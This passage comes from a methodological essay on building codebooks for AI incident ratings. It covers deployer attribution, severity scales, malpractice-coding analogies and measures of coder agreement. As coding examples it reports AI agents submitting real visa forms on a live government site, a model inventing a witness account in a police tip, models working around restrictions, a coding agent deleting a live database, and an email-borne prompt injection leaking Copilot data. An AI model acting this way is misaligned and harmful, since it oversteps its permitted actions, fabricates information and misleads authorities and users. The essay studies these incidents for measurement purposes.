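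A composite record describes many events as one. For example, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) covers multiple court cases. By contrast, the OECD's *Law Firms Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Fake Citations in Brief* (2025) is an ordinary merged record, because it collects several articles about one episode.

A few composites can account for most of a total. In the AIID search described earlier, two of the three composites contributed almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025. One was OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm. The third composite was a warning from a psychologists' association about Character.AI, a service that offers such characters.

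Some incidents have no clear boundary. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably treat the scandal as one incident or treat each family's case as a separate one.

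AIID editors may also record a campaign and one of its parts separately if both are useful to readers, so a rater who adds the two records together counts the part twice.

The best remedy is to replace the single count with separate counts of each incident's events, the people harmed and the reports about it, giving a lower and an upper figure wherever the sources give only a range. An event is a single occurrence, such as one harmful conversation or one false filing. Coders can then define an incident as all events with the same deployer, system and cause, with no more than 30 days between one event and the next. Thirty days is arbitrary, but coders who apply a fixed gap will agree more often than coders who each use their own judgment about which events to group.

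Incidents are the safest basis for the main rate, which should exclude composite records. Exact totals of events often come from deployers that investigate their own failures and publish the results, so a rate based on those totals can make these deployers look worse. Suppose one of fictitious deployer B's 5 records, from 10 million conversations, is its own statement that a fault affected 4,000 users. If the other four records involve one person each, B has about 400 persons harmed per million conversations. Deployer A, with 12 records of one person each in 40 million conversations, has 0.3. B would look more than a thousand times worse than A, mainly because it counted the users affected by its fault and published the number.

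### Twenty visa applications

A harder case involves agents running on Anthropic's model Claude, which submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department's live website during tests in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agents submitted one in May and 19 in August, and that none had been processed when the problem came to light. The forms were incomplete, and the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026).

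A rater could count twenty incidents because the agency received twenty forms and Anthropic had twenty chances to stop them. But this would make the incident rate look fairly precise, since a count of twenty independent incidents would typically vary by chance by only about 4 or 5 (√20). If one broken practice environment led to all nineteen August forms, a rater would learn little more from them than from a single form.

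Under the 30-day rule there are two incidents, one in May and one in August, with 20 events and no one known to have been harmed. If the August forms turned out to have several causes, the number of incidents would rise.

These cases also probably don't count as incidents of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their impact as minimal. Handling an incomplete form takes an agency some time, but AIID editors distinguish harm from ordinary friction. The evidence supports calling the cases near misses at most, and even that requires a plausible account of what harm the forms could have done.

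Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and wrote only of a "sensitive form on a real website", while newspapers named the State Department, so two coders could easily open two records for the same forms. They could just as easily merge separate incidents into one record, because one article can be evidence for several. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times sentence that covers the visa forms, attempts to get into other government websites and the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

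### Whose incident it is

Coders identify the deployer fairly consistently, with a measured kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.66 to 0.84. They still need a rule for incidents that involve several organisations. A workable rule is to name the last organisation that decided to use the system, or offer it for use, in the way that led to harm. If a law firm files a brief containing material fabricated by ChatGPT, the deployer is the law firm. When someone uses ChatGPT at home for personal advice, OpenAI is the deployer because no other organisation is involved.

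The organisation named in a headline is not a reliable guide to who deployed the system. The AIID's title for Incident 1658 begins with "State Farm Defense Counsel", so a search for State Farm will find it, but the law firm presumably deployed the tool. The provider is recorded in a separate field, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess it from a system's style or popularity.

Attackers also need their own field. If a stranger talks a company's support chatbot into handing over a customer's account, the incident belongs to the company, because it gave the chatbot that power. If a fraudster clones the voice of a bank's chief executive with software bought elsewhere, no incident should be recorded against the bank, because it didn't deploy the software. A social media platform that only carried the fake recording isn't the deployer either.

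Several organisations often share responsibility for an incident. Each should be assigned one whole incident in its own role, because a rating of how often harm occurs doesn't require dividing the blame. If incidents were split into fractions, a deployer's score would improve whenever another party was named. With four parties, each would be assigned only a quarter of an incident. Raters should compare organisations only with others in the same role, such as deployer or provider.

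For instance, if an update to a transcription product puts false drug doses into the notes of ten clinics, each clinic has one incident as a deployer and the provider has ten. A shared-cause label lets a rater see that the ten incidents are not independent. Fault for the update matters in court, but the incident belongs on each clinic's record regardless, because the clinic chose the product and decided how carefully its staff would check the notes, and its patients faced the risk whoever was at fault.

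Company structure causes errors that are harder to notice. AIID editors keep a parent company separate from its subsidiaries, which is right for a record, but a buyer may want a rating of the whole group. The coder should name the legal entity that ran the system on the day of the event and store its parent and brand names separately. The rater can then combine entities later, as long as the incident count and the exposure figure cover the same entities. Suppose one subsidiary has 4 incidents in 10 million conversations, or 0.4 per million, and its parent's chatbots handle 40 million conversations in all. Dividing the subsidiary's 4 incidents by the parent's 40 million conversations gives 0.1 per million, a quarter of the subsidiary's true rate.

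Published counts can also change without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor note that merging two entries for the same organisation changes its total, so a rater should keep a dated copy of the database used for each rating.

Incidents during tests need a separate count. Anthropic was both provider and deployer of the agents that submitted the visa forms, but no customer was using them. Adding such incidents to a customer-service rate would put them in the numerator, while the denominator, customer conversations, excludes test runs. They are still relevant to an insurer that covers Anthropic's own operations, for which the right measure of exposure is the number of test runs with access to live websites. The three safety tests in the AIID search are different again, because they revealed a hazard but the people typing the messages were testers, and no one outside the test was affected.

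### The corporate shield

American malpractice reporting shows the risk of letting legal paperwork decide who appears in a database. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database opened in 1990, must be consulted by hospitals before they let a doctor practise on their premises. Congress wanted to stop incompetent doctors from escaping their history by moving to another state. Insurers and others who pay a malpractice claim for a doctor's benefit must report the payment under that doctor's name.

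The duty to report applies only if the claim names a doctor. If a patient claims only against a hospital or group practice, and that organisation pays, no doctor is reported. Critics call this the corporate shield. A patient who has sued both may be willing to drop the doctor, since a payment from the hospital compensates them just as well. The rules require a report if dropping the doctor was a condition of the settlement, but not if the doctor left the case earlier for reasons unrelated to the settlement, and an outsider can rarely tell which happened.

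Suppose two surgeons each have four patients whose claims end in payment. The first works alone and gets four reports. The second works for a hospital that takes over three of the claims in its own name, so the second surgeon gets one. Comparing their report counts would suggest that the first surgeon had four times as many paid claims, even if every report were accurate. It is hard to measure how large this gap is in practice, because there is no report to count when a doctor is left out.

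Doctors fairly point out that many injuries result from understaffing or bad equipment, for which the hospital is the right name to record, and that a settlement doesn't prove anyone was careless. These are reasons to record both the hospital and the doctor who gave the treatment, and to say what each did, but they don't justify letting the parties to a settlement choose which name future employers will see.

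AI contracts can have the same effect. If a software provider promises to defend its customers and pay claims against them, the insurer's file may name only the provider and omit the clinic or bank that ran the system. Larger customers can probably negotiate such promises more easily, so their records would look better than those of smaller ones. The coder should identify the deployer from evidence of who operated the system, and record the defendant and the payer in separate fields. If the evidence doesn't identify the deployer, the coder should leave the deployer field empty, and the rater should publish the share of records with no named deployer alongside the rating.

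### A decision table

The coder works through the rows in order for each document, repeating them for each event if the document covers several.

| Question | If yes | If no or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Did something specific happen? | Continue | Store as a hazard and stop |
| Has an authority found, the user admitted, or someone with direct knowledge alleged that an AI system was involved? | Store the status, its date and the supporting passage | Mark "not established" and keep outside the main count |
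| Does the evidence describe harm, beyond ordinary friction? | Code as harm and give the harm its own status | Near miss if something outside the system prevented harm; otherwise a hazard, and stop |
| Does the database already have this event? | Add the document as a report and update any status that has changed | Continue |
| Does the document give only a total, with no separate events? | Make a composite record with lower and upper figures, outside the incident count | Count the events and the persons harmed |
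| Does an incident with the same deployer, system and cause have an event within 30 days of this one? | Add the event to that incident | Open a new incident, with a shared-cause label if needed |
| Did an organisation decide to put the system to this use? | Name the legal entity as deployer, with its parent and brands in separate fields | Private use of a public chatbot: name the company that runs it. Criminal using their own tools: name no rated deployer |
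| Did an attacker exploit the deployer's own system? | Keep the incident with the deployer and mark it as an attack | Leave the attack field empty |
| Do the sources identify who built the system? | Name the provider and give it a whole incident in that role | Leave the provider field empty |
| Did it happen during a test or internal use? | Put it in a separate tally with its own exposure | Put it in the deployment tally |
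| Is the defendant or payer someone other than the deployer? | Enter them separately and leave the deployer unchanged | No change |

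## Writing the codebook: harm, severity, cause and strength of evidence

Two coders can agree on the deployer and the number of incidents and still code the harm so differently that a rater can't use their work. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot user "spiralled". One coder enters "severe psychological harm", and the other enters "no harm" because the story mentions no doctor. A codebook settles such cases in advance by stating what evidence each value requires.

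Every field costs reading time on every record, so the codebook should include only fields that could change a rating. Besides the organisations involved, the dates and the status of the AI claim, a rating needs these:

| Field | What the coder enters | Why a rater needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One sentence on what the system did, with the supporting passage | Lets a second coder check the other fields |
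| Setting | Ordinary use, internal use or test | Determines which measure of exposure applies |
| Harm status | Occurred, near miss, hazard or unknown | Keeps near misses out of the count of harm |
| Harm type | Every type that applies | Allows comparison of similar harms |
| Severity | Facts such as days in hospital or money lost | Supports weighting later |
| Persons harmed | Lower and upper figures | Shows the scale of the incident |
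| Human check | Whether a person reviewed the output before it took effect | Separates different ways of using the same system |
| Cause | Each proposed cause, marked known or potential | Identifies repeated and shared failures |
| Evidence | Who asserts each fact and how they know it | Allows the rater to leave out weak records and recalculate |

### What the existing AI taxonomies classify

The public databases' fields cover little of this. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed 26 public fields for an incident database and checked which ones the AIID and the AIAAIC repository already had. The AIID had 7 and AIAAIC had 18, but they shared only 5: an identifier, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Neither had a field for severity, cause or software version.

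Separate taxonomies fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues divide them by whether they classify the harm or its cause.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, defines AI harm using four elements: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue that (3) has a direct link to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. A harm event definitely occurred, while a harm issue had a reasonable probability of occurring. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain that a direct link requires a clear chain of events in which the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. This test would exclude an AIAAIC entry on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene also think this entry doesn't belong in an incident database.

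Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently before peer review. The sector chart in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* has 268 entries for all coded incidents and 174 for those that met the definition, so the definition excluded about a third. These totals may count an incident twice if it involved two sectors. Incident numbers in the database have since passed 1,800, so most of its incidents have no CSET codes. The 2023 framework left severity to a future version.

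The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor illustrate it with a case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The coder first enters the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the news reports. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them and technical knowledge to infer the method (a neural network) and the likely causes (biased or limited training data). The coder links each label to a passage and marks it "known" or "potential". When experts tried the taxonomy on about 12% of the AIID in 2023, they marked about half their labels "known" and half "potential".

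Borrowing causes from similar incidents is a sensible way to suggest what engineers should investigate. Using those causes in a rating is risky, because a cause that coders assigned to a few early translation failures can be copied to later ones without new evidence. Potential causes should therefore never affect a deployer's score.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These categories are too coarse to show what failed. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any AIID-hosted taxonomy to the full database. MIT's own tracker, which uses automated coding, has come closest.

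The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is closer to a form than a taxonomy. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the system's data, model and task. The OECD intended it as a benchmark for reporting systems in many countries. The OECD's incident monitor generates some similar fields, including severity, from news articles.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a better starting point for AI agents, which act through software tools. Its 487 records separate harm that a real party suffered from failures that someone only demonstrated. For example, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, which counts as harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but this was only a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

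Kumar and colleagues also record how each event came to light, which strongly predicts harm. Only 5 of the 285 records from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and of failures without an attacker. A deployer whose products attract security researchers could therefore have many records but very few that involve realised harm.

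### How nurses code malpractice files

Malpractice coders have much more detailed files to work from. At CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, trained nurses read a closed claim's complaint, medical records, testimony and expert reviews. They then use a clinical taxonomy to code the allegation, the responsible service, the injury and the contributing factors, such as a test that nobody ordered or a result that nobody passed on. One file can have several contributing factors.

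For severity, CRICO uses a scale from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators:

| Level | Injury | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotional only | Fright without physical damage |
| 2 | Temporary, insignificant | Bruises or minor cuts, with no delay in recovery |
| 3 | Temporary, minor | Infection or a fall in hospital, with delayed recovery |
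| 4 | Temporary, major | Burns, or surgical material left in the body |
| 5 | Permanent, minor | Loss of a finger |
| 6 | Permanent, significant | Loss of a limb, an eye or a kidney |
| 7 | Permanent, major | Paraplegia or blindness |
| 8 | Permanent, grave | Quadriplegia, or brain damage that requires lifelong care |
| 9 | Death | |

A nurse can classify most injuries by checking whether the patient died and whether the damage was permanent, then comparing the case with the examples.

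The scale fits many AI incidents poorly. It ranks all purely emotional harm below a bruise, so a chatbot user who spent a month in a psychiatric ward with delusions but had no physical injury would probably be rated level 1. It also doesn't cover lost savings or a wrongful arrest. An AI codebook can use the scale for physical injury but needs separate scales for psychological harm, financial loss and loss of liberty. Coders should leave the weighting between these scales, such as how large a financial loss counts as much as a broken arm, to the rater.

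Causes are harder to code. At the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends most of Canada's doctors, nurse-analysts take the criticisms made by physicians who reviewed the case as experts and sort them into factors involving the individual provider, the team or the wider system. This is useful because it limits what the nurses must judge. For example, they decide whether an expert faulted a surgeon's delay, not whether the surgeon should have operated sooner.

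Most AI incident records contain no expert review. The closest substitutes are a court's findings, a regulator's report or an outside investigation, and coders should mark a cause as known only if one of these establishes it or the deployer admits it. This rule will leave the cause unknown in most records based on news stories. Without a known cause, an insurer can't easily judge whether a failure is likely to recur, but a coder's guess based on a newspaper article wouldn't help.

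### Facts before judgements

Coders should record facts that anyone could check in the documents before they record judgments. A rater who later changes the severity scale can then recalculate the level from an entry such as "admitted to hospital for four days, recovered fully", whereas an entry of only "moderate" would require someone to reread the documents.

The order also limits outcome bias, the tendency to judge conduct more harshly because the harm was worse. A coder who has just read about a death will tend to rate the deployer's safeguards as less adequate than if the same failure had hurt nobody. A coder who has not seen the outcome should make any judgements of conduct the codebook requires.

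Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm for a similar reason. They argue that tangible harm is easier to verify and so gives more consistent data. They give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the child cry but can't see the harm itself, which may occur even if the child doesn't cry.

Counting only tangible harm would favour companies whose products mainly affect people's minds. A deployer of companion chatbots could look safer than a delivery-robot company whose robots occasionally bruise a pedestrian. It is better to include intangible harm and code its observable traces, such as treatment, an emergency call or time off work. Distress that someone alleges without any such trace can have a separate value.

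### Explicit criteria

A severity scale that looks precise can still depend on the coder's overall impression. Agarwal and Nene propose four levels for incidents in telecoms and energy networks. "High" covers significant disruptions and major service degradation, while "moderate" covers regional outages and partial degradation. A regional power cut could easily fit both. The scale would be clearer if it defined each level by the number of customers affected and the hours without service.

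The same applies to harm to individuals. Two coders can look for the same evidence if the criterion is "a document states that the person received inpatient or emergency psychiatric care", whereas "serious psychological harm" leaves each of them to imagine the victim's state of mind. In the MIT tracker's pilot, two experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, which shows the need for such rules.

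Explicit criteria miss serious cases that nobody foresaw, so coders need an "other" value with a written reason, and the codebook needs a log of rulings on hard cases. The severity level a coder assigns also depends on how much detail the documents give, so a candid deployer may get a higher level than a secretive one for the same injury. Raters should check for this by comparing how often the facts needed to code severity are missing for each deployer.

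### Unknown is different from no

News stories leave out most of the details a codebook covers. A blank cell may mean that the answer is no, that the documents lack the information, that they conflict, or that the question doesn't apply, so each of these needs its own value.

Suppose a deployer has 50 incidents. According to the documents, a person checked the output in 10 of them and nobody did in 15. For the other 25, the documents don't mention whether anyone checked. A rater who codes those 25 as "no" will report that 80% of the incidents lacked a human check (40 of 50). Among the incidents with a known answer, the share is 60% (15 of 25). The documents establish only that the true share is between 30%, if a person checked the output in all 25 unknown cases, and 80%, if nobody did in any of them. The 60% is a fair estimate only if reporters are as likely to mention a missing check as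 a completed one, and they probably find a missing check more newsworthy.

Kumar and colleagues use the same method for contested codes. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. The share of agent-caused records with realised harm was 33% as coded and 32% without the flagged records. Recoding the flagged records to make the share as low and then as high as possible gave a range from 27% to 42%.

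They also dropped some fields from their analysis, including bands of financial loss, because too few sources reported them. A rater should do the same with any field that is mostly unknown, even if the known values look interesting.

### Few categories or many

More categories give more detail, but they also give coders more boundaries to disagree about. In tests of a taxonomy for patients' complaints about dentists, agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was 0.763 for the main categories and 0.658 for the sub-categories. Alpha uses the same scale as the MIT pilot's figure, so the coders disagreed about 24% as much as chance would produce on the main categories and about 34% as much on the sub-categories.

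Narrow categories are still useful, because a rater can merge them later but can't split broad ones without rereading the documents. Suppose two coders choose different sub-categories for 30 of 100 records, but in 20 of these both choices fall within the same main category. Merging the sub-categories raises their raw agreement from 70% to 90% and keeps the detail for anyone who wants it. In a 2019 study of misdiagnosis, Newman-Toker and colleagues similarly merged levels 6 to 9 of the severity scale into a single high-severity group. The study drew on 55,377 closed claims that CRICO's coders had classified. The codebook should specify in advance which level of detail the rating will use, so that nobody can choose the grouping that suits a particular deployer.

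Forcing each record into a single category causes a different error, because other categories that apply go unrecorded. For example, the standard database of US Supreme Court decisions, created by the political scientist Harold Spaeth, usually gives a case one main issue. In *Coding Complexity* (2009), the law professor Carolyn Shapiro recoded a random sample of cases, allowing more than one issue for each, and found that the database omitted many of the issues and legal provisions that the Court had dealt with. The choice of issue also helps determine whether the database labels a decision liberal or conservative.

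AI incidents have the same problem. A deployer might have 80 incidents, of which 50 involve false information and 60 involve a privacy breach, so 30 involve both. If coders must choose one type and always choose privacy for the mixed cases, the database will show 20 incidents of false information. If the next year's coders always choose false information instead, the database will show 50 for an identical set of incidents.

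An advantage of giving each incident a single main category is that the category counts add up to the number of incidents. A codebook can keep this advantage by having coders record every type that applies and then select the main one by a fixed rule, such as choosing the type with the most severe documented harm.

### When the categories change

Any codebook for AI will soon need changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods written before transformers, the networks behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They also note that continual revision makes years hard to compare.

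The database should record which version of the codebook the coder used for each code. Identifiers should be permanent, and a retired code should never be reused with a new meaning. CSET kept the second edition of its codebook separate from the first, which it had used to code 100 incidents. When Kumar and colleagues later added codes automatically by rule, they labelled those codes so that nobody would mistake them for independent human coding.

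Splitting a category does little damage to comparisons over time, because a rater can add the parts together to continue the old series, but moving a boundary does more. Suppose a deployer had 40 serious incidents last year and has 32 this year, but the new codebook counts psychological harm as serious only with evidence of treatment. The new rule may account for the apparent 20% fall. To check, coders can apply it to a random sample of 50 incidents from the whole database that were serious under the old rule. If 35 of them (70%) still qualify, last year's 40 would become about 28 at the same rate, and the deployer's record would have got slightly worse.

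With a sample of 50, though, the 28 could plausibly be anything from 23 to 33, and this deployer's incidents may not resemble the database average. A sample is enough for a trend across the whole database, but coders should recode all 40 of this deployer's records before rating it.

### Coding the false tip to the Philadelphia police

The false tip of July 2026 is well documented by the standards of AI incidents, and it still leaves several fields open. The Philadelphia police, whom Anthropic did not name in its October report, identified themselves in a statement, which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes at length. A coder could fill in the record like this:

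| Field | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Model submitted an invented witness account through a police tip form | Anthropic's report |
| Event date | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. | Police statement |
| Detection date | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic, as relayed by the police |
| Date police informed | 7 October 2026 | Police statement |
| Publication date | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic's report |
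| Deployer and provider | Anthropic in both roles | Anthropic's report |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's report |
| AI involvement | Admitted | Anthropic's report |
| Setting | Developer's test on a live website | Anthropic's report |
| Harm status | Near miss, flagged as debatable | The site marked the tip as spam |
| Harm type | Potential interference with an investigation | Coder's judgement |
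| Severity | No harm documented | Police statement |
| Persons harmed | None known | Police statement |
| Human check before submission | Unknown | No source addresses it |
| Cause | Known: instructions allowed form submissions. Invented content: unknown | Anthropic's report |
| Response | Internet access suspended for internal evaluations; changes to training | Anthropic's statements only |

The model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the page contained no description of the perpetrator. A coder can therefore compare what the model wrote with the page and establish that the model invented the account, without a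 theory of why it did so.

ABC News and Bot Mutiny quote the tip differently, one with "that same time period" and the other with "that time period". The difference is harmless here, but another might not be, so coders should copy the supporting passage from the original document whenever they can get it.

When filling in the cause field, a hurried coder can mistake a company's general explanation for the cause of a specific incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip may not be one of them, since nothing in the coverage shows that the model was working around an obstacle in that run. The permissive instructions are a known contributing factor because Anthropic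 admits them. They banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

The human-check field should stay at "unknown". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, so probably nobody reviewed it before submission, but that is an inference. The 72 days go in the date fields. The police complained of a "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident, but the notification came 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months. A coder should use the dates rather than the police's description.

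The police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. This independently establishes that the tip arrived and that nobody forwarded it to detectives. The evidence that a model wrote the tip comes only from Anthropic.

Both organisations also used terms that a coder should leave out of the severity field. Anthropic applied the word "minimal" to a whole group of cases, and the police spoke of grieving families. Neither description identifies a person who was harmed or a detective who lost time.

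The tip counts as a near miss because detectives could have spent time on a false lead in a murder case, but the site marked the tip as spam, which kept it from reaching them. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. A second coder could reasonably code it as a hazard instead, because a tip this vague might have led nowhere even if a detective had read it, so the record has the debatable flag.

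## Training coders and testing their agreement

Two careful coders could disagree about whether the false tip to the Philadelphia police was a near miss or a hazard. A rater can tolerate one such disagreement, but if coders disagree about a third of all records, a deployer's score depends on who coded its records. To measure how often coders disagree, a rater has two people code the same records independently and compares the results.

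### From pilot to adjudication

*Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation* (Hall, 2023) describes the usual cycle, in which researchers draft categories, write a codebook, train coders, test their agreement on a sample, then revise the codebook and test again. Once the codebook is final, they run a last formal test of agreement.

For AI incidents, three coders could pilot the codebook on the same 30 records, including some that are hard to code, and then discuss their differences field by field. Agreement will probably be poor at first. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data*, which draws on three HIV-related studies, found that a team of coders starts out with very different codes. Repeated revision and recoding can raise most codes to a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.8.

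Many pilot disagreements come from gaps in the codebook. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a heart drug, and one coder enters the harm type as "false information" while another enters "physical injury". The codebook probably doesn't specify whether the harm type describes what the system produced or what happened to the patient.

Training can take from a day to several months. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) had four law students label passages from US Supreme Court opinions by style of statutory interpretation. They revised their codebook over a semester and calculated their agreement every week. Agreement rose after the team introduced a decision chart, which broke each choice into guided questions. The final data excluded passages labelled before the students' agreement was decent. An incident database can't simply drop its early records, so coders should recode them under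 the final rules.

For the formal test, two coders independently code a random sample of records that nobody used in training. If someone picks "typical" records instead, the sample will contain too many easy ones. The rater calculates agreement before the coders discuss their answers, because after a discussion they will agree on nearly everything, even if the codebook is bad. Hall notes that consensus may improve reliability but does not establish it, since a different group might have reached a different consensus.

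Every field needs its own agreement figure. If coders agree on 98% of records in each of nine fields but on only 60% in the severity field, the average across all ten is about 94%, which hides a serious problem in the field that matters most to a rating.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter with expertise in legal argument checked each disputed case against the guidelines and chose one of the original annotators' labels. Hall warns that a third person's opinion can be as arbitrary as a single coder's. The database should keep both original codes so that anyone can see whose code the arbiter chose. If the arbiter sides with the same coder in 18 of 20 disputes, either the other coder needs more training or the arbiter shares the first coder's habits.

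Hall suggests the Delphi technique for difficult judgements. Each expert rates a case alone, sees the others' ratings, discusses the case with them and then rates it again alone. The majority rating in this second round becomes the final code. Medical researchers have found this technique fairly reliable. But testing whether the final codes are reproducible requires a second panel to code some of the same cases from the start.

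### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved severe harm:

| | Coder 2: severe | Coder 2: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: severe** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder 1: not severe** | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agreed on 80 records, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Each coder marked 30% of the records as severe. Two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 58% of records (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

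Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. With more than two categories, chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding the results.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

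**α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

The coders disagreed on 20% of the records. Pairing all 200 of their codes at random would produce disagreement in about 42% of the pairs. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.42, or about 0.53. It is nearly the same as kappa here, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing codes. On an ordered scale, it can give large disagreements more weight, so that levels 1 and 9 count as further apart than levels 8 and 9.

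Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

**chance agreement for AC1 = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)**

Here q is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of both coders' combined codes that fall in category k. With two categories, the formula reduces to 2π(1 − π). In the example, that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.66.

The measures come apart when severe harm is rare. Suppose the same coders get these results for another 100 records:

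| | Coder 2: severe | Coder 2: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: severe** | 2 | 5 |
| **Coder 1: not severe** | 5 | 88 |

| Measure | 30% coded severe | 7% coded severe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "severe" | 67% | 29% |

The last row divides twice the number of joint "severe" codes by the total number of "severe" codes from both coders.

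Raw agreement rises while kappa falls by more than half. Coders who each answer "not severe" 93% of the time would agree on 87% of records by chance, so 90% agreement is hardly better than chance. AC1 assumes that coders agree by chance only on records hard enough to make them guess, and that lopsided answers mean few records were that hard. Chance agreement under AC1 is therefore only 13%.

Kappa can be very low even when coders disagree about very few records. People who prefer AC1 reasonably object that this lowers coders' scores for correctly seeing that most incidents aren't severe. But AC1 has a worse problem for this purpose, because it can be high even when coders haven't read the records. Two people who each marked 7% of records as severe at random would be expected to score a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.85, close to the 0.89 that the coders in the example scored.

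No single coefficient is safe for rare harm, so a rater should publish the four counts along with whichever coefficient it prefers.

### When severe harm is rare

Severe incidents matter most to a rating. Both coders in the second example counted 7 severe incidents, but they agreed on only 2 of the 12 records that either of them called severe. If most of coder 1's severe incidents belong to one deployer and most of coder 2's to another, the deployer that looks dangerous will depend on the coder.

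The same pattern occurs in real data. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators check whether language models had carried out the steps of a legal analysis in human rights cases. The annotators agreed on 97% of the checks, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.14. The paper attributes the low figure to skewed data, which is probably right. But neither number measures agreement on the few steps that were missing, which is what someone looking for failures would want to know.

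A high agreement coefficient can rest on very little data. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether cited authorities supported the claims they were cited for. In one set of seven hard examples, all three gave the same answer on six (86%), and the AC1 coefficient was 0.81. One more disagreement would have reduced the 86% to 71%.

A sample of 100 is also too small when the harm is rare. By a common approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.23 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

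Enlarging the random sample is a slow way to get more severe records, because most of the added ones will be harmless. If coder 1 has marked 140 of a database's 2,000 records as severe, coder 2 could code all 140, plus a random 200 of the other 1,860. Someone should mix the two groups so that coder 2 can't tell what coder 1 decided.

Suppose coder 2 also marks as severe 100 of the 140 records that coder 1 did, and finds 4 more among the other 200 in the sample. Each of those 4 represents 9.3 records in the database, so coder 2 would have marked about 137 records as severe. That is close to coder 1's 140, but the two would agree on only 100 records. Agreement on "severe" is about 72% (2 × 100 / (140 + 137)). Without the weighting it would be 82%, because severe records make up a much larger share of the sample than of the database.

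A rating of a few named deployers needs a different agreement check, because a random sample of 100 records may contain only two or three from any one deployer. That is too few to show whether that deployer's records are harder to code than its rivals'. The fictitious deployers A, B and C have 18 records between them, so two coders can each code all 18.

### What malpractice reviewers achieved

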